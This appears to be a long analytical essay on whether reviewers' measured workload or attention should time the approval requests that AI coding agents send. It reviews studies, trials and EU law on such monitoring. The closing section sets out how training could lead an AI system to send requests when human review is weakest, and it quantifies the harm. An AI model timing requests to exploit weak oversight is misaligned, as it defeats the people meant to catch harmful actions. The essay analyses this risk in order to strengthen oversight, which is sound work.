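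Researchers who tune a model on a flawed test can choose the wrong design. In the random split that Khan and colleagues used, the most accurate models had learned from overlapping windows, which share some seconds of recording, but windows that did not overlap worked better on new people. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) describes an earlier statistical test that developers can use to estimate how far a classifier relies on recognising people.

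Besides holding people out, evaluators need to check that a personal model isn't scoring well just by recognising when a recording was made. Suppose the developer does ten minutes of easy work and then ten minutes of hard work, and the minutes are split at random into training and test sets. The model can learn that she sat slightly lower in the second block, or that one electrode had dried. White and Power tested for this in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* (2023). As Schroeder and colleagues describe the test, White and Power randomly reassigned the labels of half the blocks, which should have made the labels harder to predict. Accuracy under ordinary random splitting did not fall, so the classifiers must have been recognising the blocks and not the mental state.

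Schroeder and colleagues compared several ways of splitting three sets of memory-task recordings from 74 people. Accuracy on the same data differed by up to 12.7% with one type of classifier and up to 30.4% with another, depending on the split. They also cite a review in which 93% of studies named their testing method but only 25% detailed how they split the data. Readers therefore often can't tell whether a reported accuracy would be as high under a stricter test.

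However, the inflation is not always large. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) tested ten models on 23 near-infrared imaging tasks. Keeping training and test data apart in time lowered mean within-person accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%, and four tasks accounted for most of the drop. White and Power also found that splitting by blocks can underestimate accuracy. A high accuracy from a random split therefore doesn't show whether the model learned anything.

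### Eyes on the object

Gaze can be misleading evidence of attention, even though it seems the most direct. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly behind another car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane. In the two experiments in which the test car did not brake by itself, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had attended a class on what the car could not do.

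*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the recordings of the 76 drivers. The object came into view about 11 seconds before the car reached it, disappeared behind the car in front, and reappeared about three seconds before impact. After it first came into view, drivers who crashed and drivers who didn't spent similar shares of their time looking ahead, mostly over 90%. Having to hold the wheel made no clear difference either. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

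The drivers who crashed did differ from the others in what they expected of the car. All 21 were among the 46 who said they had trusted it to handle the situation, and an earlier analysis found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act. The drivers said this afterwards, so the crash may have influenced their answers. They were also on a test track, where they could safely find out whether the car would stop. Even so, a developer could easily make the same mistake by looking straight at the name "bookings_old" and assuming the agent has already checked what reads the table.

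Gaze over a longer period was more informative. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the whole drive for 54 of these drivers. Those who looked at the road less, stared fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to attention reminders were more likely to crash at the end. An algorithm that combined the three patterns was very good at identifying those who crashed. The researchers developed it on these same drivers, so it needs a test on new ones. But it suggests that a reviewer's behaviour over the past hour could be a better guide than where she is looking when the request appears.

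Looking away is also easier to interpret than looking. Cabrall and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving in which more time with eyes off the road was associated with less steady steering. If the developer never looks at the line of the request that names the live database, she can't have read it there, but even if she does look at it, she may not have read it.

### Oversight that people feel, show and achieve

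*Looks Fine to Me* directly tested whether body signals, gaze and behaviour predict that a person will find a fault in an agent's work. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three, with a coding agent that made the edits itself. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a visible failure that the automatic checks caught for another, and had a silent defect that passed the checks for the third. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

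In one task, for example, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

The researchers distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful participants thought they were, rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

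They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. One further task produced no usable result. The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. It also rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Most participants looked careful, doing something beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. But they examined a risk related to the requirements in only 40. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35 cases, recognised the defect in 30, and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came from general checking or reading the code. In five cases, therefore, participants had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant.

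In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5. Asking developers "Are you sure?" would therefore usually get a yes, whether or not they had missed something.

| Measure | Defect missed | Defect fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.30 |
| Confidence, second round (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 4.22 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 4.14 |
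| Eye fixations per minute | 167 | 147 |
| Time on task | 5.8 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 43% | 62% |

Thoroughness ratings tracked careful review better than confidence did, but mainly when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who usually gave high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than people who usually gave low ones.

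The gaze results show why comparisons within one person matter. Across all participants, those who fixed defects made fewer fixations per minute. But the 16 people with one success and one miss made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded, so a system trained on the group's average would have gotten the direction wrong for them. After the researchers accounted for time on task and the order of tasks, the link was too uncertain to rely on.

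The body signals were even less informative. The pulse sensor in the participants' smart glasses was so noisy that the researchers discarded its data. The watch's heart and breathing measures did not reliably differ between missed and fixed defects, or between tasks with and without a fault.

That failure might be due to the analysis as much as to how the body responds. The researchers averaged each signal over the whole task, which could hide a short burst of effort. If the developer's heart beats ten times a minute faster during 20 seconds of careful checking, the average over a ten-minute task rises by only a third of a beat per minute.

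Time on task and pauses in typing were the best signs of success. Participants who fixed a defect took nearly twice as long and spent more of that time without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. But the extra time may partly be a result of finding the defect, since they then had to repair it and test the repair. This is less likely to explain the pauses, because repairs usually add typing, although participants may also have paused while the agent made a correction. A system can measure these signs only after a review has begun, so it can't use them to choose when to ask for approval, but it could use them to query an approval that came unusually fast.

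Recent history may be another easily measured predictor. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a visible failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them, but the second group had only six people, and one more fix would have doubled its rate. Overall, participants detected about 40% of silent defects, whether the defect came before or after the visible failure in its round. That comparison is also confounded, because everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

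Participants had no competing tasks or interruptions, so the experiment can't show how other work affects review. They also reviewed finished code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The experiment does show that someone can feel confident, run tests and keep their eyes on the code without finding the fault, and that a wristband would not have detected the failure.

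### How often a warning would be right

Even a good estimator produces many false warnings when the state it detects is uncommon. Suppose the developer is overloaded 20% of the time, and an estimator correctly classifies 80% of overloaded moments (its sensitivity) and 80% of the others (its specificity). Out of 1,000 requests, 200 arrive when she is overloaded, and the estimator flags 160 of them. It also wrongly flags 160 of the 800 that arrive when she is not overloaded, so half of its 320 warnings are false.

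The proportion depends heavily on how often she is overloaded.

| Share of requests that arrive during overload | Warnings per 1,000 requests | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 230 | 17% |
| 20% | 320 | 50% |
| 50% | 500 | 80% |

Most of the results on new people are also below 80% accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity were both 70% and reviewers were overloaded 20% of the time, only 37% of overload warnings would be correct.

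False warnings matter less if waiting is cheap. Suppose the developer refuses 40% of harmful actions when overloaded and 60% otherwise, that 1% of requests are harmful, and that every request the system holds reaches her when she is no longer overloaded. Of the 320 requests it holds, 160 would have reached her during overload, and on average 1.6 of those are harmful. Her detection rate for these rises by 20 percentage points, so she catches 0.32 more, or one for every 1,000 delays. If a harmful action costs $5,000, each delay is worth $5 on average, which would justify keeping an agent idle for two and a half minutes at $2 a minute. For routine commands, where a mistake might cost a few dollars, hardly any delay would be worthwhile.

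The estimator's errors also make the effect of overload look smaller than it is. We assumed that the reviewer catches 20 percentage points fewer harmful actions when she is overloaded. But because she is not overloaded at half of the flagged moments, she would catch 50% of harmful actions at flagged moments and about 59% at the rest. A company testing whether its estimator predicts careful review would therefore have to detect a difference of only about nine points, less than half the assumed effect.

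### Personal models, shorter windows and combined signals

Researchers who favor sensors can argue that the tests so far have been too crude, and that if people differ this much, a system should learn from the developer alone and compare her with her own baseline. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* draws this conclusion from its poor results on new people, and *Looks Fine to Me* also calls for person-specific models. The argument is plausible, since the thoroughness ratings became informative once the researchers compared each participant with themselves.

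A personal model needs personal labels, however. It is easy to collect the developer's heart rate during easy and hard tasks, but a model of careful review needs examples of harmful requests that she caught and missed. Seeded test requests could supply them. Suppose the system sends her 100, half of them when she is overloaded, and she catches 40% of those and 60% of the rest. The standard error of the difference is

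√(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.098

or about ten percentage points, so the data would barely distinguish a 20-point effect from chance. At one test each working day, this takes 20 weeks, and her projects, habits and software may all change in that time. Detecting the nine-point difference that an imperfect estimator leaves would take about five times as many tests. Pooling data from several reviewers would be quicker, but it brings back the problem of differences between people.

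Event-aligned windows address the averaging by limiting the analysis to the seconds between the request's appearance and the developer's answer, or to the half minute before the request. They suit approval requests well because the software can record exactly when each one appears. However, heart rate variability may need to be measured over a longer period than the developer takes to answer. Signals from before the request can help the system decide when to ask, while signals from after it can only help decide whether to accept her answer or ask her to look again. The evidence from typing pauses and time on task supports only the second use.

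Combining several weak signals may not produce a strong one. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, the best combination of facial movement and task performance reached 52.9% on new people, compared with 51.3% for task performance alone. Adding signals can also make the results worse. *Continuous Mental Effort Evaluation during 3D Object Manipulation Tasks* (2015) trained a separate classifier for each user. EEG alone came close to 90% accuracy on the calibration task, while skin conductance hardly reached 65% and beat chance only for some people. A classifier given all the signals performed poorly, perhaps because the features were too different for it to handle. An added signal helps only if it contains information the others lack, and the task log of a developer at a desk already contains a good deal of what other signals would show.

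## Systems that adapt to a person's measured state, and the law on them

The fifth premise is that acting on an estimate of the developer's state improves her decisions. Most trials of systems that do this do not compare them with the same help, or the same delays, at times unrelated to the person's state. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with approval requests.

### How a closed loop behaves

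A system that responds to a person's state works as a closed loop. The software measures a signal, estimates the state, changes the task or its timing, and measures again, so each new reading partly reflects the change the software just made.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested a loop developed at NASA. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross, and the software could take over this tracking task. Every two seconds, it computed an index of engagement from the last 20 seconds of EEG:

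engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the strength of a frequency band. Beta waves, at 13 to 22 cycles a second, tend to strengthen with arousal. With strengths of 6 for beta, 7 for alpha and 5 for theta, the index is 10. If the person's average index during an earlier quiet period was 9, the software takes over the tracking. It hands the task back once the index falls below 9.

The software switched the task about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. The researchers had expected frequent switching, and earlier work at NASA had treated it as a sign that an index responded to the task. A developer would get little done if approval requests started and stopped that often.

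A delay in the estimate alone can cause such switching. Suppose answering requests raises the developer's workload from 40 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and the system holds requests whenever its estimate is above 55. If the estimate runs 30 seconds behind, requests keep coming for 30 seconds after her workload reaches 70. The system then holds them and her workload drops to 40, but the estimate takes another 30 seconds to reflect the drop. The system therefore switches between sending and holding requests every 30 seconds, although the payments fault is as hard as before.

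Separate thresholds for holding and releasing requests can prevent this cycle, but only if they are further apart than the change in workload the system causes. Holding requests above 65 and releasing them below 45 would not help here, because that gap is 20 points and her workload moves by 30, between 40 and 70. A gap of more than 30 points would prevent the cycle.

A threshold that is too sensitive has a similar effect, since a noisy estimate near the threshold crosses it by chance. This happened with FlowLight, a desk lamp that shows colleagues whether an office worker is busy. In *Reducing Interruptions at Work*, Züger, Corley and colleagues first turned the lamp red when a person's keyboard and mouse activity was in the top 13% of its usual range. Users complained that it turned red too easily, so the researchers narrowed this to the top 9%. Even then, 20 seconds of fast typing could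 trigger it. A later version required three active minutes to turn the lamp red, but only one recent active minute to keep it red.

Such smoothing makes an estimate steadier but slower to reflect changes. A 30-second average lags a steadily rising workload by about 15 seconds. Afergan (2014) describes other safeguards in a system for planning drone routes. The system adapts only when confidence in its estimate is high, and it changes only parts of the display that the operator has no reason to monitor.

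Approval requests are easier to handle in one respect, because a request can stay on the screen until the developer answers it. But requests accumulate while the system holds them. If it releases five at once when her workload falls, they may push her workload back above the threshold, and the sixth request will have to wait.

### Trials that compare the timing of help

Switching automation on and off at regular intervals may help people even if the timing is unrelated to their state. Prinzel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six pilots tracked better when automation switched on and off every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. Researchers who compare an adaptive system with no system could therefore attribute to the estimate of a person's state a benefit that any switching would have produced.

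To separate the two, Prinzel and colleagues divided 36 people into three groups of 12. In the first group, each person's own EEG controlled the switching. Each person in the second (yoked) group received the exact schedule of switches from someone in the first. The third group received a similar number of switches at random times. Everyone also counted rare high tones among frequent low ones.

The first group tracked more accurately, with an average error of 8.6, compared with 11.1 in the yoked group and 10.5 in the random group. They rated their workload at 64 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, while both other groups rated it at about 88. These averages include a session in which the researchers reversed the rule and gave people the tracking task when their engagement was already high. The advantage appeared in the session with the normal rule. There, the first group counted about 94 of the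 96 high tones, compared with 87 in the yoked group and 85 in the random group.

This is good evidence that the timing of help can matter. Counting tones slightly resembles review, since both require people to notice rare events. But anyone who hears a high tone knows what it is, whereas the developer can read the name "bookings_old" and still not know about the invoicing job. The experiment also had no group that tracked by hand throughout, so it shows that well-timed switches beat badly timed ones, but not that switching is better than leaving people alone.

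Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, found a similar benefit in a more realistic task. People controlled simulated uninhabited aircraft while a neural network used their physiological signals to detect high workload and trigger help. They performed better with this help than with none, and it improved their performance more than help at random times did. The improvement was also greater when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help for each operator individually instead of using a group average. The comparison with random help isolates the effect of timing if the total amount of help was the same in both conditions.

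### Trials that leave timing and help mixed

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested an adaptive radar display with 12 students who were finishing their training as air traffic controllers in Toulouse. When a student's EEG indicated high workload, the display hid irrelevant aircraft, removed all but the critical alerts, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling, and made collision warnings more noticeable. The researchers averaged the EEG workload index over 30 seconds, partly to limit how often the display changed. Each student worked through two comparable 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without.

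The display adapted more often in the hard part of the scenario than in the easy part, as intended. When the display could adapt, students handled aircraft faster (p = 0.045) and had a lower EEG index in the hard part (p = 0.04). Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although the paper's discussion presents them as confirming the result.

Keeping the radar screen less cluttered all the time might have helped just as much. The researchers argue that constant help could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test this. The main performance measure was how long students took to use the controls, which doesn't show whether they missed fewer conflicts between aircraft.

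FlowLight relies on colleagues, who see the lamp and decide whether to interrupt. Züger and colleagues installed it for 449 employees of a multinational company in 12 countries. The often-quoted 46% drop in interruptions comes from 36 of those employees, who logged an average of 4.1 interruptions a day before the lamp arrived and 2.2 after a week of using it. The study had no comparison group, and participants may have logged interruptions less diligently in the second period, which would look like a drop in interruptions.

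The logged interruptions did not differ significantly between three versions of the software, although the last version ended the most common complaints. With so few logs, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Or a red lamp may deter colleagues whether or not it tracks a person's state accurately. The researchers could have tested this with lamps that replayed another employee's day. The estimate was certainly wrong at times. One user's lamp mostly stayed green while he was debugging, when he thought interruptions did the most harm, and some people found that a green lamp invited visitors.

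Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested an eye tracker with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles ahead of a convoy. When a drone was destroyed, for example, the system showed a message or a flashing box if the student did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds. Everyone completed one mission with these cues and one without, in varying order.

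The students scored higher with the cues on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, completion time and the reporting of late air strikes. However, only those who did the mission without cues first showed this improvement. Practice may explain the difference between the two groups. If the cues and practice each added five points, students who started without cues would gain ten points in their second mission. Those who started with cues would score the same both times, because practice would make up for losing the cues. Averaging the effect of the cues over both orders would still give the correct five points.

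A harder problem is that the study didn't test giving students the same number of cues regardless of where they looked, so the cues might have helped without an eye tracker. The cues also made no significant difference to how quickly students reached their first decision after an interruption.

| Trial | What triggered the response | Comparison | Main result | Does it isolate timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
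| Prinzel and colleagues | EEG engagement index | Another person's schedule, or random switches | Better tracking, lower rated workload | Yes |
| Wilson and Russell | Physiological signals | No help, or help at random times | Better performance | Yes, if the amounts of help were equal |
| Aricò and colleagues | EEG workload index | No adaptation | Faster use of the controls | No |
| Züger and colleagues (FlowLight) | Keyboard and mouse activity | The same people beforehand | Fewer logged interruptions | No |
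| Jei and colleagues | Not looking at a critical change | No cues | Higher mission score | No |

The method used by Jei and colleagues would be fairly easy to adapt to approval requests. If the developer started to approve the deletion before looking at the name of the live database, the software could highlight the name. This would not require estimating her workload. However, like the Volvo drivers, she could look and still misjudge the danger.

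### The closest work to timed approval requests

Some earlier systems did control the timing of messages. In an interview with Avionics (2005), Dylan Schmorrow, a US Navy officer, described a system that withheld medium- and low-priority messages while a soldier was busy with a task that needed attention, but let urgent ones through. Withholding messages this way is much like deferring approval requests, but the interview gives no outcome figures.

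Other laboratory tasks are closer to review in what people must notice. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues) had participants detect failures of an automated system while a tracking task switched between manual and automatic, and compared switching based on EEG with switching by hand. *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2004) had people watch for a green letter K for 40 minutes. Neither task required people to judge whether a proposed action was harmful.

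More recent systems adapt what a language model does. *GuideAI* (Shukla, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tutor that uses gaze, heart signals and posture to adjust its explanations or suggest breathing exercises. In a preliminary study, 25 learners did better on tests of recall and problem-solving with this tutor than with one that did not personalise its teaching. The study measured learning, not approval decisions, and did not test whether the same adjustments would have helped at random times.

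*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes the closest design for AI oversight, a system for a submarine crew member who reviews an AI's explanations of possible cyberattacks. The system estimates workload from the submarine's own data, without body sensors. For example, tracking more than 15 other vessels or making three manoeuvres within an hour counts as high load.

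When load is high, the system handles more low-risk cases itself and may ask the operator to check only the riskiest step of an explanation. When outside connections make a cyberattack more likely, it asks the operator more readily. Conklin and colleagues warn that the operator could learn from this to approve whatever arrives. They therefore want the system to record every case it handles alone and to send some cases for review regardless of load.

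They call the central claim, that the submarine's data can predict worse human review, a hypothesis. The design also has more effect on whether and how thoroughly the operator reviews a case than on when she reviews it.

A trial of timed approval requests could use the yoked method. One reviewer would receive each request when the system classified her as ready, and her partner would receive it after the same delay, whatever he was doing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of harmful requests caught, the trial would need roughly 385 harmful requests in each group. If each reviewer saw only one harmful request, that would take about 770 people. Anthropic's study of permission prompts was larger, so a trial of this size is feasible.

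### Oversight and emotion recognition in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires effective human oversight but limits how employers may monitor the people who provide it. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

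Article 14 doesn't set a detection rate, limit the number of requests, or require anyone to measure an overseer's workload. A provider whose system sends hundreds of nearly identical requests might struggle to argue that oversight is effective, but a court or regulator would have to decide whether it is. A coding agent on a booking website would usually not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to the deletion of the bookings table.

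Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems, high-risk or not, that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 18, in the Act's explanatory introduction, covers emotions such as anger, excitement and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, giving the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create rules.

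An employer could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover a system that detects only whether the developer is tired, though it probably covers one that reports she is frustrated. Workload and attention are harder to classify because the recital doesn't list them as either emotions or physical states. A designer could argue that both are cognitive states rather than emotions, but that argument is weaker if the system was trained on NASA-TLX scores, since one of the questionnaire's six scales measures frustration, or if it relies on signals that mostly indicate stress.

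The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which are not binding, interpret the ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data. They count the way a person types as biometric data, so a system that infers emotions from typing could be banned even if it uses no cameras or wristbands. They also interpret the safety exception as covering the protection of life and health, but not property. The exception might therefore apply to preventing a collision between aircraft, but it would not apply to preventing the loss of a bookings table.

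A system that avoids the ban may still be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. Software that sends approval requests according to each reviewer's measured state could easily fit that description. Its provider would then have to make provision for people to oversee it, and an employer would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

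### Data protection

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any reading linked to an identifiable reviewer is personal data. Stricter rules cover health data and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely. A pupil measurement used only to estimate workload does not identify anyone, so the stricter rules for biometric data usually do not apply to it. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, so the same measurement can be biometric data under that Act but not under the GDPR.

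Health data are more likely to cause difficulty. A pulse recording might reveal an irregular heartbeat, and a record of fatigue might point to a sleep disorder. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall under the stricter rules even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. An employer would then need one of the GDPR's specific exceptions as well as an ordinary legal basis.

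European data protection authorities consider consent an unsuitable legal basis for most monitoring by employers, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely and an employee may worry about what happens if she refuses. National laws can add conditions, and an employer will often have to assess the risks to employees before starting this kind of monitoring.

The employer must also collect only the data the purpose requires. If body sensors add as little to data on computer activity as they did in the two-week study of developers' interruptibility, an employer would struggle to justify recording pulse or skin conductance.

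### The rules for cars

EU law already requires new cars to monitor the driver's state. Under the General Safety Regulation of 2019, all new cars have had to include a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. Above 50 kilometres an hour, the distraction warning must come on when a driver looks away from the road, for example at a phone in their lap, for more than three and a half seconds. At lower speeds, the limit is six seconds.

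The regulation also bars these systems from continuously recording or keeping more data than they need, and from making the data available to third parties. They must delete the data immediately after processing, which the regulation describes as taking place within a closed-loop system.

Software for reviewers could follow the same approach. The developer's own computer could process the signals, output only "ask now" or "wait", and delete everything else. FlowLight did part of this. It counted keystrokes without recording which keys people pressed, but it displayed the result to the whole office.

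Not all the reasons for monitoring drivers apply to developers. A drowsy driver can kill someone within seconds, whereas a blocking request keeps the agent from acting until the developer answers. If she is tired, she can leave it until morning, as long as waiting is safe and nobody pressures her to answer.

### For and against monitoring reviewers

The best argument for monitoring is that other people depend on the reviewer. If she approves the deletion, customers lose their bookings, and they have no way of knowing whether she was fit to decide. Asking her how tired she is may not be enough, because she may not notice. Monitoring could also protect her, because a record that 200 requests reached her while she was overloaded would be evidence that the system was at fault.

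FlowLight also shows that employees can accept a system of this kind. Of the 183 people who answered the survey, 79% wanted to keep using it and 59% felt more productive. The survey covered only people who had used it for at least four weeks, so it left out those who gave it up early. Users could also set their status by hand, which would be risky in a system that an employer uses to check whether reviewers are fit to work.

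Even so, 14% of those surveyed sometimes felt exposed. One user worried that colleagues would see a yellow lamp, which meant "away", and conclude that he wasn't working. A developer would worry more about this if a manager could see her attention score. She might hurry back to a request to avoid looking idle, or become anxious about being measured, and that anxiety could change her pulse and skin conductance.

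Monitoring could also be unfair. Estimates are much less accurate for some people than for others, so two equally careful reviewers could receive very different scores. If the employer used the scores in performance reviews, one of them would be penalized for the sensor's errors. This could happen even if the scores were originally collected only to time requests, because they would also be available to anyone who wanted to rank employees.

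Measuring a reviewer's state can also put the burden on the wrong person. If an agent asks a developer to approve 200 harmless commands, the simplest remedy is to stop asking about most of them. Measuring her fatigue leaves the unnecessary requests in place and makes data about her body part of the evidence about who was at fault if a mistake occurs.

Before using body sensors, an employer can try less intrusive options, such as holding requests until a test run ends, grouping them by agent, and limiting how many arrive in an hour. If the employer still wants an estimate of the developer's state, she could control whether it is on, with the data processed on her own machine and no access for managers. The employer would have a reason to go further only if a trial, with delays matched between conditions, showed that using the estimate helped her catch more harmful actions.

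Following the approach of Conklin and colleagues, a company could also measure the work instead of the worker by noting how many agents are waiting for answers, whether a production failure is in progress, and how recently the software changed. They think such monitoring needs no consent. That may be too optimistic in Europe, because an estimate for a post with one person on duty is still about that person. But it would not reveal her pulse, and she could check whether the company had counted the waiting agents correctly.

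## How the estimates can be manipulated

The sixth premise is that a state estimate stays reliable even when someone benefits from distorting it. Accidental errors, such as those caused by a dark window widening the developer's pupils, affect harmless and harmful requests alike. But someone with a motive to distort the estimate can make sure the error affects a harmful request.

There are three ways to interfere. Faking keyboard activity changes the signal, so the developer appears busy when she isn't. Keeping her at work late at night changes her state, so she reviews badly and the estimate correctly shows that she is tired. The third way is to change neither and choose when the request to delete "bookings_old" arrives. Better sensors help only against a faked signal, because the estimate is accurate in the other two cases.

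### The reviewer

A reviewer's incentive to manipulate the estimate depends on how others use it. If it only determines when requests arrive, she benefits from looking busy, because the system then delays them. If her manager also sees it, she benefits from looking alert and active all day.

Office workers already fake activity for such reasons. According to HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025), a misconduct hearing found that a former detective in Durham had faked keyboard activity for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in. In October 2025, Greater Manchester Police announced misconduct investigations into 26 officers, staff and contractors after a search for abnormal keystrokes on the force's devices. These cases show that an activity measure can be wrong for hours at a time and that crude faking leaves traces. They can't show how common faking is, because undetected cases aren't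 counted.

People can also learn to satisfy a monitor without faking anything. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 drivers for their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. At the time, the car estimated attention from small movements of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

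By the fourth week, escalated alerts per 1,000 miles had fallen by 64%, but drivers did not seem to be paying more attention. Initial reminders had risen by 26%, and in the seconds around them, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher than in the first week. The researchers conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the car escalated. The study was small, had no comparison group, and recorded hands and gaze only around the alerts. Even so, the result fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Similarly, a developer who is questioned about very fast approvals could learn to wait a little longer without reading any more.

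Body signals are harder to control than a keyboard, but people can learn to control them to some extent. Meissner, Bächinger and colleagues (2023), in *Self-regulating arousal via pupil-based biofeedback*, trained people for three days to widen or narrow their pupils by mental effort alone. One group of 27 saw their own pupil size on a screen as they practised, while a control group of 27 saw a recording of someone else's. The first group gained more control and kept it when the display was off. People in a separate group had some control with instructions but no training.

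However, their state changed along with their pupil size. Heart rate and activity in the locus coeruleus were higher when people widened their pupils than when they narrowed them. People also responded faster to target sounds while narrowing their pupils. *Modulating cortical excitability and cortical arousal by pupil self-regulation*, a follow-up, also reports an effect on an electrical marker of brain arousal. So a developer who calmed herself to look ready for a request might actually be calmer, but none of these experiments tested whether she would review better.

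Trying to control pupil size may also take effort. In *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation*, people's pupils responded more strongly to sounds when they were trying to widen or narrow them than when they weren't. That effort could affect a workload estimate, and it might use capacity the developer needs to review the deletion. Nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead a monitor, and in the original study people held each change for only 15 seconds.

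### The employer

An employer who wants more work done can change which sensor readings count as "ready" without tampering with the sensor. Suppose the developer's day divides evenly into periods when she would refuse 80%, 60% and 30% of harmful actions. If the software sends requests only during the 80% periods, she is available for a third of the day. Adding the 60% periods makes her available for two thirds of the day but lowers her average refusal rate to 70%. Sending requests all day lowers it to about 57%.

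The employer sees the extra output every day but may not discover a missed harm until months later, when the invoicing job fails. A series of small changes to the threshold could therefore weaken review without anyone deciding to weaken it. The log would still show that the developer was "ready" when she approved the deletion, so the mistake would look like hers.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings or the company's policy suggest. It lists several kinds of evidence that approval is real: how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, whether requests show the affected resource and the consequences, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Where software times the requests, an auditor should also ask for a record of how the threshold has changed.

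### The AI system

An AI system could end up exploiting weak moments through ordinary training. The argument has four premises.

1. A reviewer's detection rate varies with the moment, and an estimate can rank moments by it.
2. A ranking that identifies the best moments for review also identifies the worst.
3. Training rewards the system when people approve its requests.
4. The system can influence when its requests arrive.

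If all four hold, training pushes the system towards asking for approval when review is weak. The system makes requests at various times, and training reinforces whatever led it to choose the times that brought more approvals. This can happen even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone and no concept of a tired developer.

With the three kinds of moment above, random timing gives a detection rate of (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.57. Timing chosen to get approval lowers it to 0.3, so the share of harmful actions that get through rises from 43% to 70%. Timing chosen to get careful review would raise it to 0.8.

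An inaccurate estimate limits the damage from manipulation and the benefit of good timing about equally. Suppose the estimate finds the intended kind of moment 60% of the time and each of the other two kinds 20% of the time. The detection rate is then 0.66 if the system aims for the best moments and 0.46 if it aims for the worst.

The incentive also depends on how the reviewer treats harmless requests, which the table assumes are 99% of the total.

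| How she treats harmless requests | Approval rate at the best moment for review | Approval rate at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 2% at any moment | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Refuses 4% at the best moment and 1% at the worst | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Refuses 2% at the best moment and 3% at the worst | 97.2% | 96.7% |

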